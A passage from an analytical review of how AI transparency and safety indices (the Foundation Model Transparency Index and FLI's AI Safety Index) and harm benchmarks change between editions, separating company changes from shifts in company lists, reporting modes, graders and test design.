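The changed list of companies matters far more here. Starting from the 2024 average, the fall breaks down into three steps.

| Companies included | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| The 9 that stayed, in 2024 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The same 9 in 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

The five developers that left the index included the top scorer of 2024, the group behind the programming model StarCoder, with 85 points. The four that joined were the Chinese developers DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26), along with xAI and Midjourney (14 each). Together, these changes account for about 11 of the 17 points.

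Those 11 points may not be purely a composition effect. The team wrote the reports on all four newcomers, which might have scored higher if they had written their own. Some of the 8.5 points in the last row may therefore be a mode effect, caused by who wrote the reports, and the published scores can't be used to separate it from the composition effect.

The 2024 average covered only companies that agreed to take part. The team left out five others it had approached, including xAI. If it had scored those five and they had averaged 21.5 points, as the four newcomers did in 2025, the 2024 average would have been 48 instead of 58. The drop from 58 to 41 therefore partly reflects the team's decision to start scoring companies that would not cooperate. That decision gives a truer picture of the industry but makes the 2025 average less comparable with the 2024 one.

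Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 has reversed and that scores are back near their 2023 level. The six companies in all three editions averaged 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. All six scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, but the average was still 7 points above its 2023 level. The companies' ranking changed more than their average did. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta fell from first to last of the six, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

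Of the nine companies in both 2024 and 2025, seven still wrote their own reports, and their average score fell from 56 to 54. The index team took over the writing for the other two, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, whose scores fell by 5 and 37 points, an average of 21. The 19-point difference between the two groups' average declines is not necessarily the size of the mode effect.

The estimate depends almost entirely on Mistral. With Anthropic alone, the switch would seem to lower scores by 3 points. Mistral also reported in 2024 on Mistral 7B, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download, while in 2025 the team scored it on Mistral Medium 3, which is closed. Mistral earned no points in 2025 for disclosing how it had built its model, down from 15 in 2024. The closed model, the missing company report and a real turn towards secrecy could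 each have caused that drop. A score can also fall sharply without the switch, as Meta's did when it lost 29 points while still writing its own report.

Anthropic is a poor test for a different reason. It did not write a report in 2025, but its staff discussed the team's draft at length, so in practice its assessment fell somewhere between outside search and self-report.

The small average fall among the seven also depends heavily on IBM, which gained 31 points. Writer gained 16, and the other five lost points. Without IBM, the average fall is 7 points. With so few companies, the median change, a loss of 6 points, describes the group better than the mean.

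### New questions and new standards

All of these comparisons are between editions with different sets of indicators. Only nine of the 100 indicators in 2025 were unchanged. The team derived 36 from old indicators by rewording, splitting or merging them, and the other 55 were new.

Many of the revised indicators were stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as general as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development. If a company said that outsiders could reproduce one of its evaluations, it now had to publish the code and prompts.

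Other revisions made points easier to get. The team asked for the five largest sources of training data instead of all of them. It also gave credit to a company that said it lacked some information and named the party that had it, such as a cloud provider that knew how much energy a training run had used. For the first time, the team sent companies an example of a good answer to every indicator. Nearly all of IBM's answers follow the format of these examples. The examples may have helped IBM reach its record score of 95, although a company with nothing to disclose would have had little use for them.

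The new questions probably also widened the gap between the two ways of reporting. The team added indicators on the cost of building the model and on how the company organises the staff who build it, which outsiders can rarely find out. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the cost, and only those two and AI21 Labs disclosed an organisation chart. All three had written their own reports. The changes in the questions and in the way of reporting therefore probably interacted, as they did in the example of the invented institute.

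The nine unchanged indicators allow the cleanest comparison, but they are too few to show a reliable trend, because adding or dropping one disclosure moves a company's score on them by 11 percentage points. Wan and colleagues use these indicators to discuss individual disclosures and do not report an average.

Someone could run a larger check with public material by rescoring the nine returning companies' 2024 reports under the 2025 rules on the 36 derived indicators. That would take 324 decisions, about a quarter of what the team makes for a full edition. The result would show roughly how many points companies lose under the new standards when the evidence stays the same. It would probably overstate the loss, because companies that wrote for the easier standard in 2024 might have said more if the team had asked. This check isn't possible for the 55 new indicators, because nobody asked the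 companies those questions in 2024.

### Reports by companies and by the team

In 2025 the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Wan and colleagues give two explanations. Companies can disclose things that outsiders cannot find, and companies that decline to write a report may be more secretive in general. The first is a mode effect with some reactivity, and the second is selection.

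The difference varied by subject. The index's "upstream" indicators cover the data, labour and computing that go into a model, its "model" indicators cover the model's properties and risks, and its "downstream" indicators cover distribution and use. The paper states that companies without their own reports scored on 25% of the upstream indicators, 57% of the model indicators and 51% of the downstream ones. These percentages make sense as ratios to the scores of the companies that wrote their own reports. If they were shares of the indicators, the average would be 44 points rather than 25. On that reading, the self-reporting companies averaged about 14 points upstream, 17 for the model and 23 downstream, and the others averaged about 3.5, 10 and 12. These figures add up almost exactly to each group's overall average.

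The fourfold gap in upstream scores is consistent with a mode effect, since outsiders know least about how a company builds its models. But OpenAI wrote its own report and still earned at most 3 of the 34 upstream points, so writing a report did not guarantee a high score.

Much of the overall gap comes from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which averaged 78. All three sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information. The other four self-reporting companies (Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 36.5, only 11.5 points above the average for companies that had not written reports. Anthropic, whose report the team wrote, outscored all four. It earned all but two of the points that OpenAI earned.

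Wan and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of selection. They picked six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as the model's weights, its terms of use or a log of changes. A competent search should find these whether or not the company helps. The self-reporting companies averaged 4.6 of the six points and the others 3.5, so the companies that declined to report seem somewhat less open.

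That result allows a rough split of the 29-point gap. The difference on the six public indicators is 1.1 points out of 6, or 18%. If selection made the same difference on all 100 indicators, it would explain 18 of the 29 points and leave 11 for the mode. If the effect of selection were proportional instead, it would explain 13 points and leave 16, because the companies without reports earned 76% as much as the others on the public indicators, and 76% of the others' overall score of 54 is 41. The range of 11 to 16 is close to the 14 points that new information added in 2024, which is some reason to think that company reports raise scores by an average in the low or middle teens.

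The six indicators cannot support a much stronger conclusion than that. Every company earned the points for terms of use and a change log, and only IBM released its code, so the whole difference comes from a few decisions. One of these is whether to release a model's weights, which depends on a company's business strategy as well as its attitude to disclosure.

### Searchers, scorers and replies

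To test how much its own searches had missed on the six companies without reports, the team had an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 look for the same information on the companies' websites, with up to ten searches per indicator. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had overlooked on 13 indicators per company and missed information that the team had found on 8. It also returned a lot of irrelevant material, so experts had to check its results.

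Extra information doesn't always earn an extra point, but missing some on 13 of 100 indicators is a lot for a careful search. The team had used the same method in 2023 without an agent, so the first edition probably had similar gaps. Adding the agent's finds to the 2025 reports made that year's outside search more thorough than the one in 2023, so scores from the two searches aren't strictly comparable, even where the mode has the same name.

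Nearly 9 of the 13 gaps were downstream, where information is scattered across policy and help pages. Upstream, the agent found new information on only one indicator for every two companies. These six companies therefore probably scored low upstream because the information was not on their websites, rather than because the search was hasty.

Disagreement between scorers is too small to explain the trends. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, and they agreed on about 85% of decisions in 2023 and 2024 and 89% in 2025. The 2025 figure leaves 138 disputed decisions, or 10 to 11 per company. Even if the researchers had settled every dispute by tossing a coin, the standard error would have been about 1.6 points for a company's score and less than half a point for the 13-company average. However, agreement within a year does not rule out a shift between years, because two scorers who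 have both become stricter will still agree as often as before.

The companies' replies had a much larger effect. After the team sent out its draft scores in 2025, companies corrected, clarified or added to their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. A few of the changes came from the team's own efforts to apply its standards evenly. The draft average must therefore have been about 31. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising from 47 to 66.

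The gain from replies was larger than the 6-point fall among the nine returning companies. A somewhat shorter or longer reply period, or a company contact with more time to argue, could plausibly produce a change of that size. Anthropic and DeepSeek had not written reports but replied to the team's drafts, and they received the two highest scores of the six. A future edition could publish the draft scores next to the final ones so that readers could see whether companies had become more open or had argued more.

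### Disclosures that disappeared

Some of the fall appears to reflect a real loss of transparency. Wan and colleagues found several cases in which a company answered a question in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had given as 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). OpenAI stopped naming its provider of computing power, which it had identified as Microsoft Azure. It had also described in some detail how it enforced its usage policies for GPT-4, including through warnings and suspensions. In its documentation for o3, the model scored in 2025, OpenAI says only that the model can refuse to make an image if a request may break the rules.

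Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that listed the kinds of harmful content it had considered, but no such report for Llama 4. It also described its hardware differently, giving the number and type of chips in 2024 but the type and total hours of use in 2025. Meta lost the point because of this change, though total hours may be at least as useful as a chip count for estimating the computing behind the model.

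These examples are better evidence of real change than the averages, because a reader can compare the two statements directly. But the team chose them as illustrations, so they cannot show how common such withdrawals were. Each example also compares two different models, and a company may say less about a new model because it has become more secretive or because the new model is worth more to competitors. In either case, people have less information about today's models.

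They also show that reactivity can wear off. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing, energy and carbon emissions of its training, and the emissions figure was among the new information companies released in response to the index. A year later it gave none of these figures for its new model, and wrote instead that its computing providers had sustainability programmes. Writer also disclosed such figures for the first time in 2024, but it continued to do so and earned every point for computing in 2025. The 14 points of new information in 2024 therefore lasted in some cases but not in others.

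### A second measurement of the same thing

The 2025 index can be compared with a separate assessment on one subject, the protection of model weights from theft. *Do AI companies make good on voluntary commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether companies had kept promises they made to the Biden administration, including a promise to protect their weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had signed had published nothing about how they protected their weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies earned the point for disclosing their protections against theft.

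The share of companies with some disclosure seems to have doubled within a year, from 31% to 62%, but the two projects covered different groups of companies. Microsoft, for example, signed the commitments but declined to take part in the 2025 index. The standards may also differ, because one project looked for evidence that companies had kept a promise and the other for enough detail to earn a point. The first project relied only on what companies had already made public, while the index also used what seven of them wrote when the team asked.

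Wan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier project, attribute the better result to new disclosures that the index prompted. Anyone could test that explanation by repeating the earlier review with the same 16 companies and the same standard. The information that companies first disclosed in their reports to the index is now public, so an outside search should find it.

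## Company safety grades from expert panels and company questionnaires

The transparency index awards each point under a written rule, so anyone with the evidence can check a score. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index instead relies on experts, who read a file on each company and give it letter grades based on their judgement. This lets it cover matters that yes-or-no questions can't, such as whether a company has a credible plan for controlling very powerful AI. But grades from different years are harder to compare, because part of the scoring rule is unwritten and depends on the reviewers.

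### How evidence becomes a grade

The institute's staff collect public documents, press reports and the results of other groups' model tests. They also send each company a questionnaire about things companies seldom publish, such as whistleblowing rules and outside testing. They sort the evidence into grading sheets for six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

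Reviewers grade the domains they know, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each domain's score is the average of its grades, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The published letter grades are consistent with rounding down, so a score of 2.30 would be a C+ and 2.29 a C.

Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. Suppose two reviewers agree that a company deserves an A (4.0) for its internal testing and an F (0) for its outside testing. The company gets a C (2.0) from the reviewer who counts both equally, but a D (1.0) from the one who counts outside testing three times as heavily as internal testing.

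Few people grade each domain. The December 2025 panel had eight members, but the Future of Life Institute required only three grades per domain, and the published scores suggest that exactly three people graded current harms. Each letter grade is worth a multiple of 0.1, so the sum of three grades must be too. All eight companies' scores are consistent with dividing such a sum by three (2.43, for example, is 7.3 / 3, rounded), which would be unlikely with a larger group. The scores for risk assessment and safety frameworks fit four reviewers. If one of three reviewers grades a company a full letter lower, its domain score drops by a third of a point.

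### Four editions

The first edition was the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), and three more had followed by July 2026.

| Edition | Indicators | Companies | Reviewers | Companies answering the survey | Model tests used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 6 | 7 | 2 | AIR-Bench, TrustLLM, Scale's robustness test, Gray Swan's jailbreaking arena |
| July 2025 | 33 | 7 | 6 | 3 | HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, TrustLLM, Gray Swan's agent challenge, Cisco's security test |
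| December 2025 | 35 | 8 | 8 | 5 | HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, TrustLLM, Center for AI Safety tests |
| July 2026 | 37 | 9 | 7 | 5 | The same four |

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), a two-page summary of the July 2025 edition, gives a total of 34 indicators, but its counts for the six domains add up to 33. The company questionnaire had 85 questions in 2024 and about 35 in each later edition.

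The reports all use the same scale, from A+ to F. However, the Future of Life Institute's web page for the July 2026 edition describes only whole letters, without pluses or minuses. The grades in that edition's report do have pluses and minuses, but averaging whole letters could also produce those. In early December 2026, the July edition was still the latest one listed on the institute's home page.

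| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
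| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

### How stable the index has been

In its July 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute writes that it has kept its indicators "largely stable" and can therefore track how each company's practices change. The description "largely stable" is fair for the two most recent editions, since all 35 indicators from December 2025 remained. Six of the eight reviewers also stayed on. Comparisons with 2024 are much weaker, because that edition included indicators on carbon offsets and data crawling, among others, and divided safety frameworks into different parts.

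Even when most indicators stay the same, the assessment can still change. The two indicators added in July 2026, on major safety incidents and military use of AI, both went into current harms, which now has nine indicators. Reviewers appear to have given the incidents a lot of weight, since according to the report, documented harms lowered the grades of companies that had done well on benchmarks. The panel also changed. Robert Trager, a specialist in international AI governance, joined it, while Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, who had both served on the previous two panels, were no longer on it.

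The background material given to reviewers also changed in December 2025, when the grading sheets first included an explanation of Chinese AI regulation. Z.ai's score rose by 0.50 in that edition and DeepSeek's by 0.65, while the five Western companies gained 0.11 on average. Yi Zeng, a researcher based in Beijing, joined the panel in the same round. The explanation probably improved the grading, since the Future of Life Institute had cautioned in July 2025 that it was grading Chinese companies on norms, such as self-governance, that matter less in their business culture. Some of the rise may also be real, because Z.ai had disclosed more about its risk assessments. The scores don't separate changes at the companies from the effect of better-informed reviewers.

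Moving an indicator between domains can also affect scores. In December 2025 the institute moved lobbying on safety laws from governance, where it was one of five indicators, to information sharing, where it became one of ten. For a reviewer who weights indicators equally, this halves lobbying's effect on the overall score. Anthropic's governance grade fell from A- to B- in that edition, even though the report praised the company for improving its governance by sharing more about its whistleblowing policy. The reviewers considered Anthropic relatively supportive of regulation, so removing lobbying from the domain may have lowered its governance grade.

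### Current harms in December 2025

Four of the seven companies graded in both 2025 editions received a lower grade for current harms in December. Two companies' grades stayed the same, and DeepSeek's rose.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | D+ | B | C- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D- |
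| Z.ai | D+ | D | D | C- |
| xAI | D | D+ | F | F |
| DeepSeek | – | D- | D+ | D- |

The institute had replaced some of the model tests. It dropped Gray Swan's and Cisco's, which measured how well models resist attack, because nobody could repeat them on newer models. It added a set from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that covers jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) as well as deception, overconfidence and help with biological weapons. It kept HELM Safety, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM.

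The change of tests may explain DeepSeek's rise. In July the institute's first recommendation to DeepSeek was to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability", the kind of weakness the dropped tests targeted. The new tests also covered jailbreaks, but as one topic among several.

The falls have other likely causes. Anthropic scored highest on the chosen benchmarks in December, but the institute states that the company's score fell partly because it began training on users' conversations by default in August. The indicator that recorded this change in practice had not itself changed. xAI did exceptionally badly on AIR-Bench, which both editions used, but it had released a new model, Grok 4, since the July grading.

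OpenAI fell furthest, from B to C-. In December the institute urged it to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users and to be less adversarial towards alleged victims. No indicator covered such cases until July 2026, but reviewers were free to consider other things they knew and may have done so here. The B was also unusually high for OpenAI, which scored 1.68 for current harms in 2024 and 1.77 in December 2025, so it may simply have returned to its usual level after one round of generous grading.

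The change of benchmarks is therefore not enough to explain the lower grades, though it may have contributed. To measure its effect, the institute could run the Center for AI Safety's tests on the models it graded in July 2025 and ask reviewers to grade that edition's sheets with the new results in place of the old ones. (The results would still depend on the prompts and judges in each benchmark.)

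### OpenAI's C and xAI's F

Between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, which the scorecard marks with a downward arrow. Its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, and the boundary between the two grades is 2.30. If one of the six reviewers had graded OpenAI one letter lower in one of the six domains, that alone would have lowered the overall score by about 0.03 points (1/36), as much as the actual drop. The text of the July report still gives OpenAI a C+.

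OpenAI's earlier rise, from 1.32 to 2.10 between the first two editions, is too large to dismiss in that way. But OpenAI refused to take part in the 2024 survey and answered the next one in full. In 2024 the institute also lowered OpenAI's grade in information sharing (then called transparency and communications) by one step for not engaging with the survey. OpenAI's score in that domain then rose from 0.88 to at least 3.0, which added at least 0.35 points to its overall score, or nearly half of the total rise.

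xAI's overall score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 in July 2026, the first edition for which it did not answer the survey. Answering is one of the ten information-sharing indicators. A reviewer who weights them equally and changes that one from A to F takes 0.4 points off the domain, which lowers the overall score by only 0.07. The lost evidence could matter more. Almost half of the questionnaire concerns whistleblowing, the subject of three of the four governance indicators. xAI's grades did fall in both governance and information sharing, and the published letters imply that these two domains account for between a third and five-sixths of its overall decline.

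That looks like a mode effect until one compares xAI with the other companies outside the top three.

| Company | Answered in December 2025 | Answered in July 2026 | Governance | Information sharing | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | No | D to F | C to D | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | D to F | C- to D- | −0.55 |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | D to F | C- to D | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D+ to D- | D+ to D | −0.11 |
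| Meta | No | Yes | D to D+ | D- to D+ | +0.22 |

DeepSeek had never answered the survey, yet it fell slightly more than xAI overall and by the same number of grade steps in information sharing. Z.ai answered both times and had the same drop as xAI in governance. So much of xAI's drop might well have happened even if it had answered the survey. But DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are all Chinese, and if the panel gave less credit for Chinese regulation in July than in December, their grades would have fallen for a reason that did not apply to xAI.

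It is also plausible that xAI's safety practices really declined. Reviewers found large gaps in its testing for dangerous capabilities and no internal body responsible for safety decisions. They also criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors, but this could barely lower its current harms score, which was already 0.57. Meta's gains fit the idea that answering the questionnaire raises grades, although Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework. Google DeepMind's record does not fit that idea, because its information-sharing grade fell from B to C in December 2025, when it answered for the first time.

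### When a panel becomes stricter

In July 2026 OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment, but its grade in that domain fell from B to C+. Anthropic's grade also fell, by nearly half a point or more. The report describes both companies as having "maintained" their evaluation processes. Its main criticisms were that no company ran trials of how much a model helps people cause harm and that almost none had its evaluations independently reviewed. Both criticisms had already appeared in December.

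New information could explain part of this. The July questionnaire was the first to cover outside testers' financial and other ties to the company, and reviewers treated payment by developers as a limit on the testers' independence, so a company's grade could fall because of an arrangement that had existed all along. The panel may also have become stricter. Such a shift in how raters use the scale is called beta change.

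Reviewers may grade more strictly over time. They see each company next to its rivals, whose newer documents may raise reviewers' expectations. The grading sheets also now describe the standards in the EU's code for AI developers and several US state laws. The institute tells reviewers to treat these as context, not as a marking scheme, but a reviewer who has just read that a law requires something may be less inclined to reward a company for doing it.

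The grading standard can also change without any reviewer changing their mind. In the 2024 grading sheets, a B in risk assessment required "state-of-the-art" evaluation practices. As the state of the art advances, a company that keeps the same practices will drop from a B to a C.

A stricter standard can be justified, because the same precautions may be adequate for a weak model and inadequate for one that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. If capabilities grow and precautions do not, grades should fall if the index measures whether precautions match the danger, but stay the same if it measures only what companies do. Readers of the July 2026 edition need to know whether a lower grade means that a company is doing less or that its precautions have not kept up with its models' capabilities, and they cannot tell this from the letter grades alone.

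Regrading old evidence could separate changes in a company's safety practices from changes in the graders' standards. The institute publishes its grading sheets, so it could remove the dates and the names of companies and models from the December 2025 sheets, mix them with the current ones, and have the current panel grade them all. Suppose a company's risk assessment score drops from 3.0 to 2.5, and the current panel gives the old sheet 2.4. Then standards have tightened by 0.6 points, and the company has improved by 0.1 even though its score fell.

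Reviewers who know the field will recognise some old sheets anyway. The institute could ask them to guess the edition of each sheet, and if they do no better than chance, the blinding has worked. Both sets of sheets would also need the same layout and legal background. To find out whether individual reviewers had become stricter, the institute could look separately at the grades given by people who served on both panels. Four reviewers (Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur) have served on all four panels.

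The exercise would measure a shift across the whole panel much more precisely than a shift for one company. If a reviewer's two grades for the same sheet typically differ by 0.7 points, and these differences are independent, the standard error for one company with four reviewers is 0.7 / √4, or 0.35. For eight companies together, it is 0.7 / √32, or 0.12. Regrading could start with the risk assessment domain, which would take little effort because its sheets from December 2025 are only 13 pages long.

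The institute's own list of limitations omits consistency between editions, although its claim to track companies over time depends on it. The institute does acknowledge that, because it relies mainly on public information, it struggles to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, and it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. It describes benchmark results as a lower bound and expects real harm to be greater. It also acknowledges that letting experts choose their own weights makes it harder to keep grades consistent across panellists and domains.

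### Safety frameworks and reporting laws

The safety frameworks domain has a firmer basis than most because it deals with published documents. SaferAI rates these frameworks separately, on how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and who is responsible. The index has adopted the same four headings, and in July 2026 SaferAI also supplied evidence for the grading sheets, while the institute's panel did the scoring. Agreement between SaferAI and the index about a framework is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected assessments.

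According to the institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in October 2025 and again in July 2026. A rating may change because of a new framework or new criteria, but anyone who has kept the old framework can separate the two effects by rescoring it under the new criteria.

Comparing two versions directly can also reveal changes that a grade doesn't show. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took its headline from the July 2026 edition's finding that four leading companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Anthropic, for example, had replaced a commitment to pause by itself with one to consider a pause depending on what competitors do. Reviewers criticised this sharply, but Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B-, so someone who followed only the grade would have missed the change. The score may have risen by as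 little as 0.05 points, and reviewers also considered the framework the most detailed.

Companies also report under several public schemes. The G7's Hiroshima process invites them to report voluntarily on how they manage risks. The EU's Code of Practice is also voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU AI Act. The index records whether companies take part in these two schemes. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose legal obligations, and by mid-2026 each was in force or due to take effect.

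Compulsory reporting seems to make companies more alike in whether they have safety documents, but much less alike in what those documents contain. All six companies in the first edition had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but only three had done so by that December. By July 2026 five of the six had one, and the institute links the latest, fuller versions to approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU. The earlier promise and public pressure may also have contributed. The frameworks still differ in their thresholds for action, whether anyone outside the company audits them, and who can stop a release.

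Specific legal requirements can have more effect, as in China, where companies have to label AI-generated content in both visible and hidden ways and reviewers credited them for complying. But Chinese companies also have to report incidents to the authorities, and outside assessors can't use reports that only a regulator sees.

The institute found that these schemes overlap but differ in scope, emphasis and legal force. Two companies can meet all their obligations and still publish evidence that is hard to compare. New laws will also take effect at different times in different places, which can suddenly raise some companies' scores but not others'. An assessor can distinguish these increases from voluntary improvements by recording whether the law required each document when the company published it.

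## Experiments that hold the model fixed and change the test

Evaluators can give an AI model two versions of a test on the same day, which they can't do with an AI company. If the model is the same both times, any difference in its scores beyond chance comes from the test.

Comparing the two versions answer by answer also makes the result more precise. Suppose a model answers 200 risky prompts. One judge calls 20 of the answers unsafe, and a second judge reads the same answers and flags those 20 plus 8 more. The unsafe rates are 10% and 14%, and the standard error of the 4-point difference is about 1.4 points, because the judges disagree on only 8 answers. If the second judge had read answers to 200 different prompts, the standard error would have been about 3.2 points, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

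Testers can vary the prompts, the judge, or the scoring rule (for example, how severe an answer must be to count as unsafe). They can also give the model tools such as web search, change its reasoning budget (how much it may work through a problem before answering), or rewrite the system prompt (the instructions that come before a user's message). Finally, they can change how they reach the model. Most people use a consumer product such as the ChatGPT website, while researchers usually use an API, which lets their own software send prompts to the model.

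### Five harm benchmarks with their parts exchanged

Khan and Hadfield-Menell chose five benchmarks that all take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. They split each one into its prompts and its scoring procedure, which includes the judge, the judge's instructions, the scale and the threshold. Then they scored the answers to every prompt set with every procedure, which gave 25 combinations, including the five published benchmarks. Of the 13 openly available models they tested, four were ordinary chat models, three were models with their safety training removed, and six were versions that other developers had adapted, for example for medicine or finance.

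| Benchmark | What counts against the model | Average score as published | Spread with its scoring and different prompts | Spread with its prompts and different scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | The answer raises an ethical concern | 57% | 13.9 | 19.7 |
| HEx-PHI | The answer breaks policy, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 2.5 out of 5 | 9.0 | 14.2 |
| JailbreakBench | The answer contains specific harmful details | 20% | 5.6 | 10.8 |
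| StrongREJECT | The answer is specific and convincing, not a refusal | 0.21 out of 1 | 14.2 | 10.7 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | The model gives some kind of answer | 97% | – | – |

The spreads are average standard deviations in percentage points. Across the whole experiment, the median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 points when only the scoring changed and 9.9 points when only the prompts changed. If three procedures gave the same model unsafe rates of 10%, 25% and 40%, the spread would be about 15 points. The comparison must have left out the ForbiddenQuestions judge, since including it would have produced a much larger figure.

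The result is less secure than the gap between 15.5 and 9.9 suggests. Scoring mattered more than prompts for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The gap was also narrower for the ordinary chat models, which are the closest to what companies release. StrongREJECT was an exception, because changing the prompts while keeping its scoring had a larger effect than changing the scoring while keeping its prompts. The experiment also exchanged whole scoring procedures, so it can't show whether the judge model, its instructions or the threshold was responsible.

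The table suggests how to build a steadier test. JailbreakBench's judge looks for specific harmful details, and its results changed least from one prompt set to another. HarmEval's prompts produced the most disagreement between scoring procedures. HarmEval selected them with an automatic filter for toxic language, which favours offensive wording over requests with a clearly dangerous answer.

Changing the scoring also changed the models' order, mostly in the middle of the ranking. The ranks of the six steadiest models had standard deviations of at most 0.8 places across the combinations, compared with 1.3 to 2.6 places for the seven models with average ranks between about 6 and 10. A medical model and one of the finance models each moved across six of the 13 places.

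Some kinds of harm are much harder to compare across benchmarks than others. For fraud, the average correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.84, slightly above the 0.81 between fraud and other harms within one benchmark. For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69. A model's privacy ranking therefore depended more on which benchmark the tester used than on anything specific to privacy. Political campaigning and hate had the same problem. Many of the disputed answers explained something, such as how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, without giving instructions. One judge would count the explanation against the model, while another would do so only if it included step-by-step detail.

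Thresholds are another source of disagreement, because few benchmarks have an agreed scale of severity. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Khan and Hadfield-Menell counted scores of 4 and 5 on HEx-PHI's scale as unsafe. Counting scores of 3 as well could have raised the unsafe rate but not lowered it, even with the same judge and answers.

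### Shared formats across 56 benchmarks

A much larger study suggests that the form of a test can matter more than its subject. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 ability and safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. They dropped four benchmarks on which most models scored nearly the same and four with formatting problems.

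For the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared score format predicted agreement between two rankings about twice as well as a shared subject did, with estimated coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. The formats were multiple choice, free text that has to match a set answer exactly, and free text that an AI judge scores. When the tests were instead divided only into those with an AI judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and a shared subject no longer predicted agreement.

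Rankings from a multiple-choice version of SGBench, a refusal benchmark, resembled those from other multiple-choice tests more than those from refusal tests with free-text answers. Similarly, in bias tests, results for gender and race within the same benchmark were more alike than results for gender in two different benchmarks.

This evidence is weaker than an experiment that varies only the format, because benchmark makers chose the format and the questions together. Multiple-choice refusal tests may cover different topics from free-text ones. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) recommends always reporting the format and running each safety test in paired multiple-choice and open-ended versions, which would remove this doubt.

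The finding also weakens a common check on a revised test, which is whether the old and new versions rank the models alike. The two versions might agree only because they share a format, not because they measure the same construct. A team that replaces multiple-choice questions with free text and an AI judge should expect the ranking to change even if the subject matter stays the same.

### Repeated runs and irrelevant details

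Even with the same prompt and scoring, a model may answer differently each time. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation separately from the effect of small changes to the prompt. It studied how models choose under risk, which matters for safety because a risk-seeking agent may take dangerous shortcuts.

In their basic task, the model chooses between a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens in an imaginary game and a sure payment. The team varied the payment from 5 to 15 tokens and offered each amount 50 times. From the choices, they estimated the certainty equivalent, which is the payment at which the model values both options equally. A model that is indifferent to risk compares only the average payoffs, so it gambles when the payment is below 10. In this experiment, such models switched from gambling to taking the payment as it rose from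 9 to 10 tokens, so their estimated certainty equivalent was about 9.5.

The team measured two kinds of stability. Sampling stability is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent across repeated runs of one prompt. Perturbation stability is the largest difference in results between versions of the prompt that should give the same result. Both measure spread, so a higher number means a less stable model.

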